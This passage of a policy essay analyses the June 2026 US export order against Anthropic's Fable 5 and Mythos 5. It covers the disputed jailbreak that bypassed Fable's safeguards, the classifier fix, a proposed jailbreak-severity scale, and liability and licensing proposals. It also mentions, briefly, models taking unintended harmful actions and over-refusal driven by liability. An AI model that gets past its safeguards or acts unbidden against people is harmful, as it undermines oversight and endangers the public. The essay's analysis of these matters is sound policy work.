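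The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. as an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if Anthropic gave foreign nationals access without a licence. He did not say why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

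| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to a small number of approved partners |
| 12 June | Withdrawn from everyone | Withdrawn from everyone |
| 26 June | Still restricted | Cleared for a list of US companies and agencies |
| 30 June | Controls withdrawn | Controls withdrawn |
| 1 July | Available again worldwide | Available again to the approved US organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

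*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list of 26 June had more than 100 names. In his second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick said that the department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. The letter also exempted the foreign employees of Anthropic and of the listed organisations.

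The government let Mythos 5 back before Fable 5, even though Mythos has fewer safeguards. This was probably because officials knew which organisations would use Mythos, whereas almost anyone could sign up for Fable.

### Why a bar on foreigners stopped everyone

Nationality is much easier to establish than purpose because governments record it and print it in passports. Even so, Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in an afternoon. It described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Wybitul estimates that an identity check costs just under $2, so checking 200 million people would cost almost $400 million, and some of them would still borrow someone else's account.

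A passport wouldn't always have been enough to show whether someone was barred. US export rules don't treat permanent residents as foreign nationals, so a French engineer in Boston might have needed to show immigration papers too. Many people also use Claude through another company's product, and Anthropic may not know who they are.

The order also covered Anthropic's foreign engineers. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, write that up to 70% of technical staff at leading AI companies are foreign-born, and conclude that such a ban locks most of the engineers out of their own models. This probably overstates the effect, because some of those engineers have become citizens or permanent residents. But Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that a bar on foreign staff could exclude some of the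 researchers needed to fix the problem. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Schneider that the Biden administration had generally exempted emerging technologies from the deemed-export rule because of the rule's effect on American business.

Even a perfect nationality check would have been a poor way to identify dangerous users. It would have excluded a Canadian hospital engineer and admitted an American extortionist. The check makes more sense against foreign intelligence services, the stated concern of one of the regulations Lutnick cited, but those services can pay an American to open an account.

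Users who lost access could also turn to other models. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised that businesses anywhere could download and run it. Graylin and Rosenwasser regard this as a response to the order. Z.ai must have trained the model by then, so the order could only have affected the timing and the advertising.

### Two accounts of the same bypass

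David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, put the government's case in a public post on 13 June. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had bypassed the guardrails that separate Fable from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. He said the administration then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, but he refused. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports that Sacks called the export control a reluctant step and wanted it lifted once Anthropic fixed the fault. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks also said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

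If Sacks was right about the facts, the government had good reason to act quickly. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, which Anthropic considered "uniquely attractive to malicious actors", and only the safeguards kept its full abilities from the public. Someone else might have found the same gap while officials waited for a proper investigation. Waiting therefore risked irreversible harm, such as a cyberattack on a hospital, whereas the government could reverse a withdrawal within weeks, as it did.

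Anthropic responded to the order the same day in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. In the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, Fable had identified a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic thought that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

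On 30 June Anthropic published further tests showing that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Amazon's report also demonstrated how to exploit one flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce that demonstration, and the eight models it named included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weakest.

Sacks and Anthropic were partly talking about different things. Sacks said that people could get past the safeguards, and Anthropic said that the people who did so had obtained nothing special. Both could be true. A bypass that has produced only harmless information has done very little damage, but Anthropic would still need to know whether the same method could produce dangerous information.

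To find out, someone would have to try Amazon's technique on tasks that weaker models can't do and see whether Fable did them. Anthropic could run that test, and it says the technique exposed no cyber capability unique to Mythos, but it also had a strong commercial interest in that answer. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #2*, thought Anthropic was very unlikely to be wrong because a mistake would have damaged its credibility so much, but he didn't think outsiders could rule out a mistake until they could verify the technical claims. McGuire said he didn't know whether the fault had needed fixing within half a day or could have waited for more discussion.

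On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order, the results of testing other models against the same standard, and the criteria for lifting the restriction (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, denied that the order had rested on a phone call and attributed it to the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reports. He said that such assessments were the job of another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. These statements are compatible, because very strong safeguards can still leave more risk than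 officials will accept. If that is what happened, the two sides disagreed about how much risk was too much, and more tests of the model might not have resolved the disagreement.

### What ended the order

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited the bureau's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He therefore withdrew them on grounds of risk, but outsiders can't tell how much the classifier and the promises each influenced the decision. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos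 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, had reported a few days earlier that it was unclear what Anthropic had needed to do to satisfy the government.

The new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic doesn't specify in its announcement how many cases it tried or how much they varied. By the rule of three, it would have needed about 300 independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is above 99%. It would have needed more if some attempts got through, as a few apparently do. Anthropic says that when this happens, the model may provide some information, but not enough to help an attacker.

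That is good evidence that Anthropic fixed the fault Amazon reported, but little evidence of how safe Fable is overall. Suppose ten techniques could each bypass the safeguards, and the classifier blocks one of them 99% of the time. The other nine would still work. Fixing one weakness often fixes similar ones too, so the real improvement might be larger, but a test of the reported technique can't measure that.

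What the two sides believed doesn't make the figure easier to interpret. If Anthropic was right that any of eight models could do the same work, blocking Fable from doing it prevented almost no harm and made the model less useful for ordinary debugging. If Sacks was right that Amazon had found a way to a cyber weapon, closing that route was worthwhile, but the government also needed some reason to think no similar route remained open. CAISI's tests of the new safeguards may have provided that reason.

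### A scale for jailbreaks

The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious Amazon's finding was. Anthropic has proposed a method, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Under the version it outlined on 30 June, reviewers would score each jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
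| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | The same technique works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

This scale would have clarified the June dispute. Anthropic and Sacks disagreed mainly about capability gain and breadth, and an independent tester could have examined both by running the technique on a range of tasks and comparing the results with other models' results. With the scale, the two sides might also have avoided using "jailbreak" for both a trick that produces routine debugging help and one that unlocks everything Mythos can do.

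The outline doesn't explain how to combine the four scores. One jailbreak might be widely shared online and work immediately, but give people only what free tools already offer. Another might take an expert a month to find, but unlock all of the model's hacking abilities. Each would score high on two criteria and low on the other two. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about which was worse, and the outline doesn't set a score at which a developer should withdraw a model or a government should step in. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

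As with marginal risk, the score for capability gain falls each time a stronger model becomes widely available. Capability gain was also the criterion on which Anthropic had its best argument in June. The criterion is still reasonable, since SB 1047 also excused some help that people could get elsewhere, but a regulator might want to give it less weight than Anthropic would.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

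When someone in Toronto asks Fable a question, the model stays on a server and only the answer reaches Canada. Export law applies more easily to a reactor shipped abroad or a drawing emailed there. Rozenshtein writes that the government might claim to control the model's weights, its answers, or any access to the running model.

The law applies most clearly to a model's weights. An engineer who handles the weights has the technology itself, so showing them to a foreign colleague in California could plausibly count as a deemed export. But a control on weights alone wouldn't affect ordinary users, who never receive them.

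The export regulations count information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item as "technology", so an answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool might qualify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's letter named the models rather than any answers, and didn't specify which controlled items the answers would help make. The answers also don't exist until somebody asks for them, and BIS has said that potential access to technology isn't a release.

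The claim based on access to the running model is the broadest of the three and has the least support in past practice. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions since, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The *Harvard Law Review* essay adds that a deemed export requires a release that reveals the technology, but Fable's users see neither its weights nor its source code.

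The government could reply that users can extract much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has often accused Chinese developers of this. In response, the essay compares distillation to reverse engineering object code, the form of a program that computers run. Engineers can sometimes recover the source code from object code, but giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States still isn't a deemed export. The comparison is weaker for users in other countries, because sending object code abroad has long counted as an export. But someone who uses a hosted model from abroad receives no code.

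Lutnick's legal grounds raise further doubts. He relied partly on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and partly on a regulation that applies when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about that risk, but knows of no precedent for using the regulation against every foreign person in every country. Deciding when a risk is "unacceptable" takes as much judgement as deciding when it is "unreasonable" under SB 1047.

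Rozenshtein thinks the government would have had to defend such a wide ban as a precaution, arguing that Fable's safeguards were inadequate. A court would then have had to examine the disputed evidence about the bypass as well as the meaning of "export".

### The lawsuit, the bill and the November rule

Legion LegalTech, a US customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, had built its platform around Fable 5 and sued the government on 23 June. According to The Next Web (2026), it asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, arguing that the order went beyond what the export control statute allows, and said it would seek an injunction. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, and no ruling appears to have followed. Courts usually won't judge an order that is no longer in force unless the dispute is still live, so this case may never settle whether access to a model is an export.

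Congress could settle it by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS license remote access to controlled items as well as their export. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, five months before the order, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee. FDD Action, a lobbying group, was still urging its passage on 25 June in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill will lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

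Critics of the June order cite the bill as evidence that BIS doesn't yet have this power. Its Senate sponsors seem to agree, since they said that current law "does not explicitly address remote access" (Office of Senator McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). But Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt about existing law, so an unpassed bill is fairly weak evidence of what that law means.

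A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 dealt with part of the problem by controlling chips. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. A law firm's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the rule narrows the bureau's old position on remote access but doesn't entirely overturn it. Inspectors can check where a customer is headquartered and how many chips serve it much more easily than they can check who is typing questions into a model.

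The same rule deleted the unenforced export classification for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If the bureau wants to restrict another model, it can write to the model's developer alone, as it did in June, or create a new classification. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary classification with published technical thresholds, so that every developer would know in advance what worries the government.

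### The four premises in June 2026

The case partly counts against the first premise, that a breach depends on whether the model made a difference. Anthropic compared Fable with other models in about two weeks and got a clear answer for the flaws in Amazon's report. The report contained specific outputs, so anyone with access to another model could give it the same program and see what it found. Anthropic's comparison covered only the flaws that Amazon happened to look for, however, and a similar comparison for a nerve agent would be much slower because someone would have to try each model's advice in a laboratory.

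The order was an unusually easy test of the second premise, which is about telling users apart, and Anthropic still couldn't pass it. Approval by name worked better. The Commerce Department cleared more than 100 organisations for Mythos 5 in two weeks, although it approved institutions rather than their individual employees.

Testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before its release, but Amazon reported a bypass within days. The third premise would lead us to expect this. Anthropic had warned at the launch that narrow jailbreaks would probably turn up, so the bypass doesn't mean the testers did poor work.

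This episode least supports the fourth premise, that evidence after release is late and stays with the developer. The evidence arrived within days and came from another company, Amazon, and Anthropic knew of no resulting harm. Anthropic then took both models offline in under five hours. But unlike a typical outsider, Amazon has skilled researchers and a close relationship with Anthropic. The public also had to rely on what the parties chose to reveal. If the weights had been open, nobody could have withdrawn the models. McGuire said that if the administration kept to this approach, he couldn't see how it could permit an open-weight model as capable as Mythos.

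Anthropic and the administration were also already in conflict. Earlier in 2026 the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. In August a federal judge ruled that the label was illegal punishment for the company's criticism (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). In September a divided appeals court panel sided with the Pentagon in a separate case (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).

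This history makes it hard to infer from the order how dangerous officials thought Fable was. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) found it unclear why Anthropic's models had been singled out, and noted speculation that the government was targeting the company. However, the government lifted the order in less than three weeks, and OpenAI also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model in late June under pressure from the administration. But OpenAI had received only a request, while the order to Anthropic was backed by criminal penalties.

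## Rules that are easier to check and what they leave out

A rule against enabling critical harm may be worth having even if nobody can verify that a developer has kept it. Courts could enforce it after a disaster, as they enforce drivers' duty of care after a crash. Before rejecting the rule, legislators also have to compare it with the alternatives, most of which are easier to check because they cover less of the danger.

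### A duty of care that courts judge afterwards

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes SB 1047 as creating a duty to take reasonable care against critical harms, or as spelling out a duty that negligence law already imposed. A developer under such a duty chooses its own tests and safeguards and doesn't need a certificate before it releases a model. If a disaster follows, a court examines what the developer knew, what else it could have done and what that would have cost.

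The prospect of a lawsuit can change what the developer does before any harm occurs. In an earlier example, a model added an expected $100 million a year in losses, and the developer could remove the risk for $20 million a year. If the developer expects to pay for all the damage, it saves money by taking the precaution, and no inspector has to tell it to. It also knows more about its own model than an inspector would.

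The economist Steven Shavell explained in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) when this reasoning fails. A company has too little reason to prevent harm if it can't pay for all the harm it might do, or if its victims are unlikely to win in court. Both conditions could easily hold in an AI disaster.

Suppose the expected annual loss of $100 million comes from a 1-in-3,000 chance each year of an attack that does $300 billion of damage. A developer worth $30 billion could pay only a tenth of the $300 billion, so its expected payments are $10 million a year and the $20 million precaution no longer saves it money. Payments also cannot compensate the people killed in the attack.

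Missing evidence weakens the incentive in the same way. If the developer could pay in full, but victims could prove the model's part in only one attack out of ten, its expected payments would again be $10 million. If both problems applied, its expected payments would be $1 million. A developer might gain by keeping poor records, unless courts counted the missing records against it.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have become disasters, so that developers paid for the larger risk while they still had the money. But a court would have to estimate how likely the disaster had been, which is nearly as hard as judging the risk before release. Congress could also make lawsuits easier to bring, and a House Democrat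 circulated a draft bill to do so in October 2026, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

Liability can also make a developer too cautious. Suppose that answering advanced chemistry questions earns a developer $5 million a year, is worth another $200 million to the chemists who ask them, and causes an expected $10 million of harm, which the developer would have to pay for. The developer does better by refusing all such questions, although the public then loses far more than it gains. A court should take the chemists' loss into account and so find that answering was reasonable. But a developer that can't predict the verdict may refuse anyway, and the chemists are unlikely to sue it for refusing.

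### Leaving responsibility with the user

Some critics of SB 1047 thought the developer of a general tool shouldn't be responsible at all for what users do with it. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and argued that the law should regulate the finished application. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a related argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so they would put most defences where people can see that context.

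US courts have sometimes taken a similar view. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously held that social media companies hadn't aided a terrorist attack just because the Islamic State used their ordinary services. But that case was about knowingly helping a crime, and a careless company can be liable for harm it didn't intend.

The comparison with a motor is also weaker for a hosted model, because the developer handles every request and can refuse the next one. Manufacturers already have to allow for some of their customers' behavior. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court held that a carmaker must take reasonable care to design a car that protects people in a crash, even if the driver causes the crash. But courts are more reluctant to hold manufacturers liable for customers' deliberate crimes.

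Ng's argument is convincing for help such as ordinary debugging, which has many lawful uses and adds little to what criminals can already do. It is much less convincing when a developer knows that its model can supply a hard-to-find step in making a weapon and could withhold that step from most people with little downside.

If developers aren't held responsible for what their users do, the law has to rely more on rules about users' conduct, which are comparatively easy to apply. US law already makes it a crime to develop or possess a chemical weapon, so the police can arrest the man with the nerve agent before he reaches the station. They would look at his purchases, glassware and messages, and a court could convict him without deciding whether a model had helped. The remaining danger comes from attackers whom nobody notices in time, and from those whom punishment doesn't deter because they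 live abroad or expect to die.

Other conduct rules apply to businesses that use AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required written risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affect decisions such as hiring. They think a small firm might have needed both just to advertise a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. An inspector could easily check whether the firm had written them. But someone planning a mass poisoning won't comply with such a rule, and an honest business can't detect a dangerous tendency that a model acquired in training.

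### Published plans and audits

California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act require large developers to follow their own safety plans. If a developer commits in its plan to 200 hours of test attacks on its safeguards and its records show 190, it has not followed the plan.

Penalizing developers for breaking their own plans gives them a reason to make vague promises. A developer that promised only "appropriate testing" might do 20 hours of it and still comply. An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its plan can also miss a danger that the plan doesn't mention. Publishing the plans helps a little, because customers and journalists can compare them, and a victim's lawyer can later ask why one developer promised so little.

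A regulator could prescribe the tests instead. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares such specific rules with broad principles, such as a requirement that models be safe and secure. Specific rules are easier to enforce and give developers more certainty, but they quickly become outdated and can encourage companies to follow a rule's wording rather than serve its purpose. Principles take more resources to enforce but can adapt as the technology changes.

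Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, under close supervision, and adding specific rules as regulators learn more. They assume that officials are better at assessing whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed instructions. If that is right, adopting rules too early because they are easy to check could commit everyone to tests that don't measure the danger. But this supervision requires officials who can recognise inadequate practices, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that regulators have limited expertise and information.

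*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. An official can confirm the hire by reading the contract. What the audit can establish depends on whether the auditor checks that the developer followed its own plan or judges whether the plan is good enough.

### What a computing threshold misses

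Each of these laws also has to define which models it covers. SB 1047, SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act all use a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, although SB 1047 added a minimum cost. The threshold is easy to state, and an engineer can estimate whether a model exceeds it. A common estimate of the number of operations is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which are the pieces of text in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold. Training it on another 5 trillion tokens would put it over, though its capabilities might be almost exactly the same.

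In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave evidence that a threshold of 10^26 training operations now misses many of the models it was meant to cover. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had used fewer operations than that to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. If the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2024 can be matched with about 10^25 in 2026.

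A model below the training-compute threshold isn't a frontier model under SB 53, so the duty to publish risk assessments wouldn't cover most of the year's Claude models unless computing that Kaplan didn't count brings their totals over the threshold. SB 1047's ban wouldn't have covered them for the same reason. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computing used to train the models had usually been too high, so outsiders need the developer's records to check even this simple number.

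Ball and Ramakrishnan had predicted much of this in July 2025. They pointed to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many leading models at mathematics and coding but was almost certainly trained with too little computing to reach the threshold. Models like it improve when they spend more computing on an answer, which happens after training. Hundreds of small models running together might also be more dangerous than one large model, even if none of them reached the threshold.

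They also list questions that make the total computing used in training hard to define. If a training run fails halfway and restarts from a saved copy, the law has to specify whether the wasted computing counts. It also has to specify whether to count computing that a developer uses to generate training data with another model. A developer close to the legal threshold would have a reason to choose whichever counting method kept it below.

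A lower threshold would cover more dangerous models, but also many harmless ones. Legislators could instead cover any model that shows a dangerous capability, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers might then avoid looking for them. Developers might also avoid publishing what they find, and the public learns most of what it knows about the risks from them.

### Duties on large companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies that build the most powerful models. For example, they suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. An inspector could check this from the company's accounts. The list of such companies also changes more slowly than the technology, and it excludes small firms.

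An inspector could look at how an AI company works as a whole. Staff might steal a secret training method or sabotage a safety system, and neither danger depends on how much computing went into a particular model. A company might also use a powerful model internally for months before anyone outside hears of it. Regular reports on the whole company could cover these risks. They would also avoid disputes over whether a modified model counts as new, because the company would report any major gain in capability.

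A company might try to split its spending between subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could deal with this, since banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one. A sudden split would also be easy to notice because there are so few companies at the frontier.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take a second objection more seriously. If dangerous capabilities spread to cheaper models, a smaller developer could release one without reaching the spending limit. They write that they have no "very good answer" to this. Strict controls on who may possess or use such models might threaten personal liberty, and would probably need international cooperation to work. Ball and Ramakrishnan would still regulate the largest companies and invest heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

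A spending threshold determines which companies have to obey a rule, but not what the rule requires. Legislators could require those companies to do anything from publishing safety information to accepting constant inspection, as nuclear plants do. If legislators combined the threshold with SB 1047's ban, an inspector would know exactly which companies the ban covered but would still have to judge whether each model's risk was unreasonable.

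### Approval before release

Under a licensing system, a developer can't release a model until an agency approves it. Anyone with access to the agency's register can check whether a model has been approved. But the agency first has to decide whether the risk is acceptable, using the same tests and forecasts the developer would have used.

Licensing changes what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General would normally have had to prove that a risk was unreasonable, so inconclusive evidence would have favoured release. A licensing agency can instead delay release until the developer persuades it that the model is safe enough. That might prevent a disaster, but it would also make lawful users wait for models that turned out to be safe. An approved model could still have an undiscovered jailbreak, and a licence can't protect anyone from a model that its developer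 releases openly abroad.

The US government already has a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. An executive order of June 2026 called for giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Mollenkamp of CQ-Roll Call described it as establishing voluntary reviews by federal agencies, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) nevertheless calls the result licensing in practice. After what happened to Anthropic that month, a developer that receives a voluntary request has reason to think that refusing could have consequences.

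In August, Democratic senators asked the White House to explain its "current policy and approach to limiting access to advanced AI models", according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026). Without a published standard, a developer can't know what it has to show, and an outsider can't check whether officials treat developers alike.

### The federal bills

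By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several bills that would give the government's role a firmer legal basis, but none had become law. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, has two versions that are easy to confuse. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, began with a 269-page draft in June that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Obernolte introduced a narrower bill in July as H.R. 9925, with Trahan among its cosponsors. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte hasn't formally joined the new version.

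The table compares the July bill with the three later proposals, which Hashim and colleagues describe.

| Proposal | Who examines the models | Power to stop a model | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July (H.R. 9925) | Outside auditors, and licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Emergency orders | Overrides many state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
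| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | Independent verifiers | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Keeps stronger state laws |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | No release of an advanced model without approval | Keeps stronger state laws |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Keeps stronger state laws |

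H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), combines a computing threshold with thresholds for revenue and spending over the previous three years.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Reports on new models and serious incidents |
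| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | A published safety framework, a yearly audit against it, and registration |
| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | An assessment by a licensed verifier at least every six months |

The spending limits spare smaller companies what a release from Jay Obernolte's office calls "unnecessary federal red tape". But however much a company spends, none of the duties apply until it crosses the computing threshold. The bill lets an official raise that threshold but not lower it. If algorithms keep improving, the threshold would need to fall to keep covering models with the same abilities, because they would take less computing to build.

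The yearly auditor would report whether a large developer had substantially complied with its own framework. For very large developers, a licensed verifier would also judge whether the framework and other precautions were good enough. The bill's standard is that a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is.

This test is weaker than the one negligence law would apply. Suppose a model brings $10 billion a year in benefits and carries a 5% chance each year of an attack that does $2 billion of damage. The expected loss is $100 million a year, and the developer could remove the risk for $20 million. Under Learned Hand's comparison, omitting the precaution is unreasonable because it costs $20 million and would prevent an expected loss of $100 million. The model still passes under the July bill's definition without the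 precaution, because its $10 billion in benefits outweighs the $100 million expected loss.

The Secretary of Commerce would apply another test, and could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, with the same $1 billion threshold for damage. Read literally, the definition of "imminent" requires the risk to exist now but doesn't require the disaster to be near. A 5% chance of $2 billion in damage might well qualify, so the Secretary could suspend a model that the verifier had correctly passed.

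All of these tests depend on the 5%, which nobody can observe before release. The July bill therefore brings back the judgement that made SB 1047's ban hard to verify, and splits it between a private verifier and an agency. It also keeps SB 53's exclusion for public information, so officials would still have to work out what an attacker could have learned elsewhere.

The verifier would have strong reasons to be careful. The Commerce Department would have to revoke its licence if models it had verified did not meet the standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. That could encourage a verifier to recommend more corrections than a model needs. Victims of a disaster could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The bill sets no penalty for a developer whose model falls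 short of the standard, though regulations under the bill might require corrections. If a shortfall posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

The agency's decisions would at least leave a better record than the June order against Anthropic did. An emergency order would have to describe where the risk came from and what would end the restriction. In June, members of Congress had to ask for both. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and the developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. A court could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but wouldn't decide for itself how dangerous the model was.

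The bill would also be the only legal route for restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use export law for this, although they might argue they were acting on other grounds.

The later proposals would give officials similar decisions. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The Act would require approval before release, and Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Trahan's revision would impose no binding federal safety standards, but officials would still need a way to decide which models were dangerous enough to block.

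The SAFE AI Act would set safety standards that models have to meet. If a standard required a model to fail 500 specified weapons tasks, an evaluator could check it by running the tasks, but the model might still help with a task that wasn't on the list. A standard that prohibited unacceptable danger would cover every task, but the evaluator would still have to make the same judgement as before. The draft also lets CAISI limit how fast a company's capabilities grow or the inputs to development. Inputs such as computing would be easier to measure, but as Kaplan's figures show, capabilities can grow quickly without them.

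*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, describes the plan as a minimum standard that states can build on, with civil penalties and emergency powers against serious and immediate dangers. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three later proposals, but note that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The plan would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. That would cover a model that breaks into a hospital's computers without being told to, but it wouldn't clearly cover a model that answers a question from the man with the nerve agent, because he carries out the attack himself.

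Senate negotiators have considered combining the two main approaches. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. An agency could then act before a disaster and a court after one. But if the agency had approved a model, the developer would probably cite the approval in court as evidence that it had taken reasonable care.

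### Guarding other steps in an attack

Some rules don't depend on the model. To build a virus from its genetic sequence, most people would have to order DNA from a company, and many suppliers check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. A law could require all of them to do so. An inspector could then send a disguised order and see whether the company shipped it, which would give a much clearer result than a jailbreak test.

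In an experiment described in 2024, researchers at MIT, including Kevin Esvelt, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 DNA suppliers, and 36 sent them. Screening was working badly, but the experiment identified which suppliers had failed and what they needed to fix. An inspector could repeat it the following year to see whether they had improved.

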